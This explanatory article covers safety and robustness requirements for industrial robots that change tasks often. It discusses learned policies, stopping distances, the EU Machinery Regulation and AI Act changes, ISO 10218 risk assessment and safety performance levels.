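# Technical robustness and safety requirements for robots that change tasks frequently

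## What changes when a robot changes its task

A flexible robot is one whose owner often changes its task, tool, workpiece, surroundings or software. Examples include an arm that packs boxes in the morning and loads a machine in the afternoon, a humanoid that moves between workstations, and a wheeled warehouse robot that takes typed instructions. Technical robustness and safety requirements are the requirements set by laws, standards and engineers to keep such a robot working as intended, without injuring anyone, through these changes.

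Most industrial robots repeat one job, although ISO (2025) defines an industrial robot in its draft robotics vocabulary as a reprogrammable, multipurpose machine. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes today's manufacturing robots as mostly statically programmed and poor at coping with variation. But *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) traces a shift towards collaborative robots, which companies can set up quickly, move between frequently changing processes and run close to workers.

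Safety practice developed around robots that do one fixed job. Assessments cover the robot application, which includes the robot's tool, its intended use, the task program and the workpiece, as Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content*. In ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO (2025) classifies the robot alone as "partly completed machinery" and states that only an application can be validated as collaborative. Strictly speaking, then, a new gripper or workpiece creates a different application from the one assessed. This happens every few years with a conventional robot, but may happen several times a day with a flexible one.

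### The parts of a robot

The body of an industrial robot is usually an arm, a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven joints. An arm on a driven base is called a mobile manipulator. The tool, or "end-effector", such as a gripper or welding gun, bolts onto a mounting plate at the end of the arm. In ISO's vocabulary, the tool is separate from the arm, and in a workshop it is often the easiest part to swap. Some sensors measure the robot itself, such as its joint angles, while others, such as cameras and force sensors, measure its surroundings.

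The controller consists of a computer and power electronics. It calculates the joint angles that will put the tool in the desired pose, meaning its position and orientation (inverse kinematics), and drives the motors to those angles. It runs two layers of software. The control program determines what the robot is able to do, and only the manufacturer can modify it after installation. The task program defines the particular job, and the user writes and rewrites it.

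Many industrial robots also have a separate, simpler safety controller. It reads speeds, positions and signals from devices such as emergency-stop buttons and laser scanners, compares them with set limits, and halts the arm when a value crosses one. Each such protection is a safety function, which means its failure would raise the risk of injury. ISO's 2025 standard covers protective stops, speed monitoring, monitored standstill and limits on stopping time and distance, among others. Nelson Shea says it requires more than twenty safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. Because the safety controller holds no representation of the task, a mistake in the task program leaves the stop intact. However, somebody chose its limits with a particular tool, load and floor plan in mind, so they may not suit a new task.

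A robot may also have a learned policy, which is a trained model that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction, into movements. The policy outputs a target, the controller carries it out, and the safety controller can interrupt the movement.

### Three ways to give a robot a task

The oldest way to give a robot a new task is to teach it. An operator leads the arm by hand, or steers it with a hand-held pendant, to each position the job needs, and the controller stores the positions and replays them. For each new task, someone teaches new positions and then runs the program to check the path and the result. This is slow, but a person has watched every movement before production starts. ISO distinguishes pose accuracy, the gap between the commanded pose and the average of the poses the arm reaches, from pose repeatability, how closely those reached poses agree with one another. Teaching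 can work with an arm that is repeatable but inaccurate, because the operator put the tool in the right place to begin with. If a model computes the pose from a camera image, the arm must be accurate as well.

A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements directly. Developers train it largely on recordings of robots at work, many of them remotely controlled by a person. Such data is scarce. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) puts the largest collections at about a million episodes, compared with some 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for a large language model. Developers often record fresh demonstrations and train the model further for a new task, although in principle a new written instruction is enough. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine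 its behaviour.

With a robot-use agent, a general reasoning model chooses the robot's movements. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. The model receives camera images and the state of the arm, reasons in text, and outputs the next pose. Inverse kinematics converts the pose into joint angles, and the controller moves the arm until it arrives or something blocks it. The model gets its next images only after the movement ends. A round of reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds on one of the fastest chips they tried, and occasionally more than half a minute. If a person steps in during a movement, the model receives no image of them until the movement is over, and it would react too late even if it received one sooner, so something faster has to stop the arm.

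Such an agent can be given little information. In the simulated tests in *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), the model received two small camera images per turn, twelve numbers for the state of the arm and gripper, a description of the robot, eight general rules for handling objects and a limit of 80 calls. It never received the objects' true positions or any signal of success, so it had to infer a missed grasp from where the gripper's fingers stopped.

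*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) presents another kind of agent, which writes programs. It inspects the robot's software interfaces, builds its own library of commands and composes programs that read the sensors and adjust the motion as they run. In one episode, its first grasp missed and knocked over a ketchup bottle. The agent detected the failure from the gap between the robot's fingers and a camera view, then planned a new grasp for the fallen bottle. The recovery is impressive and the mistake was harmless, but trial and error is a poor method for handling a heavy or sharp object beside a person.

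How well a general model controls a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. In tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, general models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools. Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that an existing robot with an internet connection could therefore gain these abilities through a software update alone, but grants that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

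All this makes the idea of a robot application harder to apply. A taught robot's task program exists before the work begins, so an assessor can read it or watch it run. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may have no task program, only a one-sentence instruction and the model's weights. A program-writing agent writes its task program during the job, and perhaps nobody reads it.

### Robustness, reliability, adaptability and safety

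People use the words reliability, robustness, safety and adaptability loosely, but a robot can have one of these properties without the others. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, takes most of its definitions from an international specification. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and NIST adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Kube and colleagues use adaptability to mean the ability to take on new tasks, environments or robot bodies with little manual work.

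The phrases "given conditions" and "defined conditions" matter because a reliability figure applies to the conditions under which it was tested. A change of task may alter those conditions, in which case the old figure is still correct for the original test but no longer describes the robot's current work.

A robot's success rate at a task does not measure its safety. A robot that stops whenever anything moves nearby is usually safe but useless, though a two-legged robot may fall over if stopping cuts power to its motors. A robot that places parts correctly 99% of the time fails about 20 times in a shift of 2,000 parts, and the percentage does not show whether those failures were dropped parts or blows to somebody's hand. Its arm can also strike a worker during any of the 1,980 correct placements.

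Fraunhofer IKS engineers trained a simulated arm by trial and error to carry a cube to a goal while a human worker entered the workspace in different ways. They then measured its safety rate and success rate separately over 10,000 scenarios. Each protective measure they added to the learned policy raised the safety rate, and all of them together raised it further. But the measures sometimes intervened when the policy would have finished safely on its own, so the arm completed fewer tasks. Fraunhofer IKS judged this loss acceptable, but a factory might not. The temptation to loosen a cautious safeguard is strongest where the work changes often and unnecessary stops accumulate.

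A robot can also be robust to changes in its surroundings and fairly reliable on familiar tasks without being able to adapt to new ones. Tang and colleagues compared their agent with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on simulated tabletop tasks. When the camera, lighting, background or similar conditions varied, both lost about 11 or 12 percentage points of success. When the scene stayed the same and only the instruction asked for a different task, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 0.75%, while their agent's fell from 74.4% to 57.4%. They report that π0.5 tended to carry out the task it had learned in that scene. This kind of failure is awkward for safety because the robot moves confidently while doing the wrong job.

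In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that reliability and safety should be kept separate. She points out that a gun that is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert is just as reliable in a crowded shopping mall, but no longer safe. Her engineering example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Giving a proven robot a new task is the same kind of reuse.

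The phrase "technical robustness and safety" itself comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an independent expert group, which made it one of seven requirements for AI systems. PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety* quotes the group's definition: systems should reliably behave as intended while minimising unintentional harm and preventing unacceptable harm, and this "should also apply to potential changes in their operating environment". The requirement has four parts:

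- resilience to attack and security
- a fallback plan and general safety
- accuracy
- reliability and reproducibility

The guidelines are voluntary, unlike the legal duties on machine makers, and were written for all AI systems. On a robot, the four parts have physical consequences. An attacker who gets into the network may be able to move the arm. The fallback, what the robot does when it cannot safely continue, has to deal with the object already in the gripper. Accuracy includes positioning error measured in millimetres, and reproducibility is harder to achieve when a model may produce a different path for the same instruction.

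### Four kinds of change

This example uses an invented robot and invented figures. The robot has a wheeled base and one arm with 20 kg of moving mass. A learned policy directs it according to written instructions, and a separate safety controller can stop it. The robot first sorts 0.5 kg parts, then loads 5 kg castings into a machine, and later hands tools to a worker. After that, it receives a software update. The arm stops from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds when carrying a 0.5 kg part and in 0.6 seconds when carrying a casting.

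If the arm brakes steadily, its stopping distance is half the speed multiplied by the stopping time, which gives 15 cm with the part and 30 cm with the casting. The extra weight explains only part of this increase, because the total moving mass grows by about a fifth, from 20.5 to 25 kg. In this example the controller also brakes more gently, to keep the casting in the gripper and the base on its wheels.

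**A new task with the same equipment** changes where the arm goes and when. If the robot starts sorting the same parts into bins on its other side, for example, the load and stopping time stay the same, but the assumptions about the path, the clearances and where people stand may no longer hold. ISO defines a robot's operating space as the space it uses to carry out the motions of its task program, so a new program changes that space. A new path can also pass near a singularity, an arrangement of the joints in which a modest movement of the tool requires a joint to rotate very fast. Part of the arm then swings round quickly and unexpectedly.

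**A new tool, load or layout** invalidates physical assumptions behind the original safety assessment. The castings double the stopping distance, so the safety margin the installer calculated for the small parts is now 15 cm short, even if the task program has no errors. A longer gripper extends the arm's reach. Its weight also counts towards the rated load, the maximum the arm can carry without loss of performance, so an arm rated at 5 kg cannot take both a gripper and a 5 kg casting. The controller needs the new values, and ISO's standard has separate clauses on setting the payload and the tool's reference point. On many arms that detect contact from motor effort, a wrong payload value can make the arm miss a collision or detect one that did not happen. Moving a table or the robot's base can invalidate the original assessment as much as a new gripper can, by creating a place where the arm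 can trap somebody.

**A new instruction to a general model** may change nothing in the equipment, the code or the weights. When a supervisor types "hand the worker the cutter", two assumptions can fail at once: that somebody foresaw the task when they judged the robot safe, and that the model will do what the sentence means. The instruction also deliberately brings a person within the robot's reach. The worker's hand may be 5 cm from the tool, so even the 15 cm stopping distance at 1 m/s is too long. The safety controller applies the same limits whether the robot is holding a cutter or a cardboard tube.

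**New software or weights** undermine the evidence from earlier tests because those tests ran on a different policy, even though the arm, the loads and the floor plan are unchanged. An update that improves the handover may also alter how the arm swings a casting round, a task nobody meant to change. An update to the safety controller is more serious because it can alter the stop function itself. Someone other than the owner may make the change, since, as Isola notes, updates to a robot's intelligence can happen entirely in the cloud when the model runs there.

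## What the law requires of a machine whose behaviour can change

From 20 January 2027, the main safety law for machine makers in the European Union is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet the "essential health and safety requirements" in Annex III, compile technical documents, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For most machines, including most robots, no outside inspector takes part. A factory that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties.

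All this happens once, before first use. A manufacturer who later learns that a machine does not meet the requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it, but the usual trigger for a new assessment is a "substantial modification". A robot that changes tasks several times a day therefore depends heavily on what its manufacturer foresaw at the start.

The law also treats a machine as having a definite job, defining machinery as linked parts joined "for a specific application". The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), equate a specific application with well-defined operations for which the product is designed. They mention machines that learn, but describe them as learning new actions within defined tasks and structured surroundings. A robot that accepts any typed instruction fits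 this description poorly.

### Duties on the control system

Under the part of Section 1.2.1 of Annex III that applies to all control systems, the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This ban expressly includes the machine's learning phase. In the example robot, the learned policy may not raise the arm's speed limit to finish sooner, and a supervisor may not shrink the zone in which a person's presence stops the arm just because the arm stops too often.

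The law still allows harmless changes, and some changes are necessary. For example, someone has to enter the new payload before the robot loads 5 kg castings, and a wrong value could be dangerous. Section 1.3.6 also requires manufacturers to make the selection of different operating conditions safe and reliable. A short menu of approved loads would probably meet this requirement better than a field that accepts any number.

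Once the machine has received a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping, and no piece it holds may fall or fly out. The example robot's manufacturer therefore cannot make the robot brake harder to shorten its stopping distance with a casting if the casting would then leave the gripper. A lost network connection must not create a hazard either, which matters for a robot whose model runs in the cloud.

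Three further duties in section 1.2.1 apply only to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed for varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- It must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year after collection.
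- People must be able to correct the machine at all times, in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The movement space is the easier half of the first duty, because a safety controller can compare joint angles and the position of the base with fixed limits without any information about the job. But the regulation gives no guidance on how narrowly a manufacturer has to define the task. "Handling objects of up to 5 kg" hardly restricts the robot, since it includes sorting parts, loading castings and passing somebody a cutter. A list of three named jobs is much more restrictive, but the safety controller cannot recognise when an instruction is not on the list, so something else has to.

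The requirements of Annex III are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. This may matter for the task limit, since no existing method recognises every unsuitable instruction.

The regulation states the duty of correction just as briefly. Correction presumably means changing the behaviour itself, for example by disabling a learned skill or restoring earlier weights. An emergency stop, which the regulation requires separately for most machines, only halts a movement. Where relevant, manufacturers must also design self-evolving machines to respond appropriately to people and to communicate comprehensibly what the machine is about to do and why. This would apply to the tool handover in the example if the robot counts as self-evolving.

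### Logs and software records

Section 1.2.1 requires all control systems to have a second log, separate from the one-year log of safety decisions. This log traces interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service, for five years after each upload. Both logs serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the section gives an injured worker no right to see them.

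New weights for the learned policy may not be recorded in the five-year log, because the policy is not necessarily safety software. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, partly fills this gap. The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to the installed software or its configuration. It must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. Manufacturers have to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against accidental or deliberate corruption. These rules are hard to apply to a cloud model, because on a literal reading it is not "installed on" the robot.

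Many position papers asked for a delay to the cybersecurity provisions in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but in April officials at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) foresaw no delay. At that time, European standards bodies were aiming to publish EN 50742, a standard for the two sections, in October. On 5 November 2026, the expert group endorsed a chapter of official, non-binding guidance. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the chapter explains section 1.1.9 but only two points of section 1.2.1, the ones on withstanding attacks and on the five-year log. A few weeks before the duty takes effect, manufacturers still have no official explanation of "defined task and movement space".

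### When a change makes somebody the manufacturer

In Article 3 of the Machinery Regulation, the European Union defines a substantial modification by several conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Somebody modifies the machine, by physical or digital means, after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the modification.
3. The modification affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
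4. The new hazard or greater risk requires either guards or protective devices whose addition means altering the existing safety control system, or additional protective measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength.

Under the fourth condition, a change can make a machine plainly more dangerous without being substantial, if a lower speed, a warning sign or a simple fence is enough to deal with the danger. The condition was also written with hardware in mind. Correcting a policy's bad behaviour with more training, for example, does not add a guard. A new software filter on the policy's commands is harder to classify, because elsewhere the regulation allows safety components to be software.

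Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer. They must assess the risks, compile the documents, declare conformity on their sole responsibility and go through the assessment procedure for that type of machine. In a linked assembly of machines, these duties cover only the machines whose safety the modification affects. Private users who modify their own machine for their own use are exempt. Article 17 sets a lower threshold for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who installs a different policy before reselling the robot could therefore take on duties that a factory making the same change would not.

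Suppose the example robot's owner moves the sorting bins to its other side, where workers walk past. If the manufacturer's documents provide for different bin positions, this is ordinary use and requires no new assessment. If they do not, the owner's legal role depends on how the workers have to be protected. If the owner needs to add another laser scanner and alter the safety controller to accept its signal, all the conditions are met and the owner becomes the manufacturer. The owner does not become the manufacturer if a fence bolted to the floor would protect the workers just as well, even though the hazard is the same. If the policy counts as self-evolving, the robot's new path must also lie within the movement space the manufacturer defined.

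The castings increase an existing risk because the arm now needs 30 cm to stop instead of 15. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking force, slowing the arm from 1 m/s to about 0.7 m/s brings the distance back to 15 cm. Slowing the arm adds no guard, so the modification is not substantial. But a wheeled robot holding a 5 kg casting at arm's length might also tip over. If it needs a heavier base to stay upright, and the original manufacturer never planned for such loads, the stability condition applies and the owner becomes the manufacturer.

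Typing "hand the worker the cutter" is probably a use of the robot rather than a modification, so Article 18 would not apply and the original manufacturer's duties would matter instead. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour, and to design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. A company that sells a robot with an open text box can hardly call dangerous commands unpredictable. It can forbid handovers in the instructions for use, but a written prohibition alone seems unlikely to satisfy a duty to design out the danger. The owner also has responsibilities, since separate EU workplace law requires employers to provide equipment suited to the work.

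Whether the software update is a substantial modification depends almost entirely on the second condition, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change. According to the recitals, the risk assessment should cover future software updates that the manufacturer foresees when the machine goes on the market. A planned update is not a substantial modification even if it changes how the arm swings a casting, but the manufacturer should already have assessed its risks, which is difficult for weights that do not exist yet. The regulation does not specify whether a statement like "we will improve the policy from time to time" is enough for an update to count as foreseen. If the owner retrains the policy on their own recordings, or another company supplies a replacement, the manufacturer may not have foreseen the change, and the answer then depends on the remaining conditions. It is also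 unclear who carried out the modification when a supplier sends an update and the owner installs it.

Oddly, under these rules, fitting a second scanner purely to protect people can create a new legal manufacturer, while the update may not, even if it changes the robot's behaviour the most.

### Which learned systems need an outside assessor

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need stricter assessment. Part A covers machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" used for "ensuring safety functions", whether a company sells them separately as safety components or builds them into a machine. Their manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The reasons given in the recitals are the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

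Whether a learned system needs outside assessment depends on the words "ensuring safety functions". The example robot's policy chooses every movement, but a separate, conventional safety controller protects people, so the policy needs no outside assessment. If the owner replaced the laser scanner with a neural network that recognises people in camera images and triggers the stop, that network would probably be in Part A. In its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advises that the assessment procedure covers only the embedded learned system, not the complete machine.

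Conventional person detectors and safety logic units are in Part B. Their manufacturers can assess the products themselves if they fully apply standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of Part A products cannot use this route, even if the standards improve.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the dispute over its meaning affects almost every learned system on sale. Most models learn during training and then run with frozen weights. Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers these models too, because their behaviour emerged from learning and is just as hard to predict. Intertek sells commercial testing and assessment services, so it gains from a broad reading, but that does not affect the technical point. KAN's *Safe machines* (2021), from a German body for occupational safety and standards, had already noted that learned strategies can be hard to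 assess and verify even when they no longer change in operation.

The wording of the regulation gives good support to the narrow reading. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that keeps changing, and the regulation refers elsewhere to evolution during a machine's lifecycle. The 2021 proposal listed all software ensuring safety functions, "including AI systems", and legislators replaced this with the present wording. The recitals exclude "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Supporters of the narrow reading can cite the first half of this phrase, since a frozen network no longer learns, but opponents can cite the second half, since nobody programmed the network's behaviour in the ordinary sense.

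The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better. Freezing a network does not make it less opaque or less dependent on its training data, and a rule limited to safety components that keep learning in operation would cover very few products. But the narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and a court could adopt it. The Commission's guidance might have helped, but IBF Solutions reports that the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its editorial group in October 2026.

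The term "self-evolving" also determines which machines are subject to the task limit in section 1.2.1, where it is not confined to safety functions. On the narrow reading, no specific requirement to stay within a defined task applies to a robot with a frozen vision-language-action model, only the general requirements for all machines. A robot-use agent that writes and stores new skills might be "partially self-evolving" even with frozen weights, because its stored skills change what it does next, but the regulation does not address this case.

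Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to keep machine learning out of safety functions, which lets them avoid both a notified body and the argument about "self-evolving" in Annex I. This is mostly sensible for now, because a simple stop that compares a speed with a limit is much easier to verify than a neural network. But a learned detector that recognised people more reliably than a scanner would take longer and cost more to bring to market. Also, no outside body examines the policy that determines whether the robot swings a casting past somebody's head, however much that policy changes.

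### How the AI Act's duties will reach machinery

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the product's own safety law requires third-party assessment. Annex I of the AI Act divides these product laws into Sections A and B. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, alongside those laws. For products covered by Section B laws, the duties come mainly through changes to those laws.

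Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to Section B. The Commission must now adopt delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers from the legislature, to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They must apply by 2 August 2028, and Parliament or the Council can block them by objecting. The amending text names the provisions they have to reflect:

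- Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping automatic logs
- Article 72, on monitoring products after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The list omits Article 43(4), which matters more than most provisions to a robot that changes. The article requires a new assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. But when a system continues to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A manufacturer could use this exception to agree on the limits of later learning before the first sale.

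Since Article 43(4) no longer applies to machinery, whether a change is a substantial modification depends on the Machinery Regulation's own definition. That definition also excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned, so the practical loss may be small. But it does not state what a plan must contain, whereas the AI Act's exception requires a documented description. The delegated acts could add that requirement, because the documentation duty belongs to Section 2. They could not easily add the exception itself, because the Commission's new power extends to adding requirements to Annex III, and the definition is in Article 3.

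The move has also made the rules for outside assessors less certain. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had advised that its members could assess learned safety systems without becoming full notified bodies under the AI Act if they met certain conditions. That advice relied on Article 43(3), which also no longer applies to machinery.

### Does the change leave a gap?

Supporters of the move argue that it removes duplication without lowering protection. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers writing before its final adoption, describe it as a switch from two cumulative sets of rules to one, with equivalent protection for health and safety. The European Union requires the delegated acts to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, and set their deadline with the stated aim of avoiding a legal gap. The same amending regulation postponed the AI Act's own high-risk duties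 for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machinery will not fall behind other products if the Commission adopts the delegated acts on time. The Machinery Regulation's duties on software, learning and logs apply earlier, from January 2027.

The first argument for the opposite view is that much remains unwritten. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, the stated aim is to reorganise duties rather than eliminate them, but the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. Some AI Act duties are not on the list. Article 25 requires suppliers of AI components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider of a high-risk system needs, and Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it. Both would help when a robot maker buys its AI model from another company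 and a factory then changes the robot's work every day. Monitoring and incident reporting are on the list, but they are continuing duties on a company and fit awkwardly into an annex about the design and construction of machines.

The standards are also incomplete. Until the EU recognises standards on high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on recognised AI Act standards. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* mentions plans for a separate request to write standards for AI-enabled machinery. At the April meeting, the European Commission said it would carry over older machinery standards with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. Ahmadi and Haas point out that manufacturers must still assess the risks by current technical standards while these specific ones are missing.

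On balance, the case for a gap in time is weak unless the delegated acts are late. The case for a gap in content is stronger, particularly for suppliers and users. But the largest omission predates the amendment. Even under Section A, the AI Act's high-risk duties would usually not have applied to a learned policy that moves the arm while a conventional system protects people, because such a policy does not put the robot into a category that needs third-party assessment. The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 reinforce this by stating that functions serving only automation or performance optimisation are not safety functions.

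### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the CE procedure for industrial robots. Federal law instead places a continuing duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. General rules on machine guarding and on isolating machines from power during maintenance also apply to robots. The national robot safety standard, which adopts ISO 10218, is voluntary, but it helps show which hazards and precautions the industry recognises.

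This suits a flexible robot better in one respect, because the employer's duty applies whether or not a new task counts as a modification. It therefore covers the castings, the cutter and the update equally. But nobody has to demonstrate the robot's safety to an authority before selling it, and an employer may struggle to recognise a hazard that exists only in a model's new weights. The supplier is better placed to find such a hazard, but is accountable mainly through product liability, after somebody is hurt.

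In August 2026, China published a draft standards system for humanoid robots, which is a plan of the standards the field needs and imposes no duties on manufacturers by itself. Proposals for mandatory standards followed in December. Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail mandatory standards. If the proposals become final, humanoid makers will have to meet them before selling their robots, as they must with the Machinery Regulation in Europe.

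## Repeating the risk assessment when the task changes

A risk assessment is a structured search for the ways a machine could hurt somebody, followed by a decision on what to do about each one. The general standard for it is ISO 12100. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets out the steps in a guide to machine control systems:

1. The assessor defines the machine's limits, which are its space, its lifetime and its intended use, including the materials it may handle. Foreseeable misuse belongs here too.
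2. They look for hazards in every phase of the machine's life. Teaching, clearing jams, cleaning and maintenance need particular attention because people have to intervene by hand.
3. They estimate the risk of each hazard from the severity of the possible injury and its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether a person could still avoid harm.
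4. They decide whether the risk is low enough.
5. If it is not, they reduce it, preferably by designing the hazard out. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings and training last. The European Union makes this order binding in the Machinery Regulation.
6. They check that the measure has not created a new hazard, and go round again until the risk is acceptable.
7. Somebody validates the result by testing whether the protective measures work as the assessment assumed.

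IFA requires the assessor to go through this loop separately for each hazard and each task. A robot with one task and 30 hazards needs 30 passes, but with ten tasks it could need 300.

The assessor also has to begin by assuming that the machine has no protective measures. Even if a robot's learned policy has steered around people in every demonstration, the assessor cannot count that as protection unless somebody has shown that it is dependable enough to be a safety function. The first step is also difficult if the robot accepts typed instructions, because nobody can list all the uses in advance.

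### The robot and the application

ISO 10218 divides risk assessment between two parts. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine because its manufacturer does not know what it will hold or who will stand next to it. The manufacturer assesses the arm and its controller, and provides safety functions for others to use. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) finds that the 2025 edition of Part 1 replaced the 2011 edition's six paragraphs of guidance on risk assessment with a single requirement to follow ISO 12100. ISO is now revising ISO 12100 (ISO, 2026).

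Part 2 covers the finished application. The assessor is usually an integrator, a company that combines the robot with a tool and a workplace. Many factories buy the equipment and put it together themselves, and Nelson Shea warns that they may not realise Part 2 applies to them.

The new edition of Part 2 puts more emphasis on the application, which changes with every new tool, workpiece or program even if the arm stays the same. An assessment of the arm alone could not distinguish between the two loads ISO (2025) uses as an example: a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, and a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless.

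The example robot also has wheels, so its driving needs a separate risk assessment. In a reader's comment under The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), Akshay Chalana points out that the new edition covers arms on mobile platforms, potentially including humanoids, but not the hazards of their moving around.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) recognised both parts on 7 September 2026, so authorities in Europe presume that a robot built to them meets the legal requirements they cover. This recognition was made under the old machinery directive and expires on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation takes over. For the presumption to continue after that, the European Commission will have to recognise the standards again under the new law.

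The United States adopted both parts in full as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, published by the American automation industry's association, A3 (2025). The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026) describes a third part, which American and Canadian experts wrote for companies that use robots and which has no ISO equivalent. This part is useful for flexible robots because it is the user who keeps changing the task.

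### How dependable a safety function has to be

When a protective measure relies on the control system, the assessor must also decide how often the measure may fail. Engineers grade this using the performance levels in ISO 13849-1. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the measure unable to protect anyone. The last column converts IFA's figures into years of continuous operation.

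| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These failure rates are tiny for one robot but add up across a fleet. If 1,000 robots each work 4,000 hours a year, and their protective stops have the highest failure rate that level d allows, about four stops will fail each year. A failure can injure someone only if they need the stop before anyone notices the fault.

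To find the level a function needs, the assessor answers three questions in a decision tree called the risk graph. Could the injury be permanent or fatal? Are people in the danger zone often (for example, more than once every 15 minutes) or for long periods? Could they get out of the way? The required level ranges from a, if all the answers are favourable, to e, if all are unfavourable.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made most of this unnecessary by requiring level d for safety-related control functions, along with "category 3", a design in which no single fault disables the function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition has largely dropped this blanket rule. Part 2 now lists nearly every conceivable safety function with its own default level. The default is d for a protective stop, which is triggered by a device such as a laser scanner,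 and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. An emergency stop needs only c, presumably because it backs up the other safeguards and depends on somebody pressing a button. Part 1 also creates a class of very weak robots for which level b is usually enough, but an arm with 20 kg of moving mass is unlikely to qualify.

Designers can depart from a default if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. This option probably suits a robot with a fixed task better than one whose tasks change. An integrator might justify level c for a protective stop because the robot handles only light, soft parts, but that justification no longer holds once the robot starts handling castings. Meeting the default costs more at the start but remains adequate through more task changes.

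A performance level measures only how often a safety function fails, not whether its settings are right. If the scanner is set for a stopping distance of 15 cm, the example robot's stop function can meet level d and the robot can still travel 15 cm too far with a casting in the gripper. IFA notes that safety functions reduce risk only if they are defined correctly.

### From plastic parts to castings

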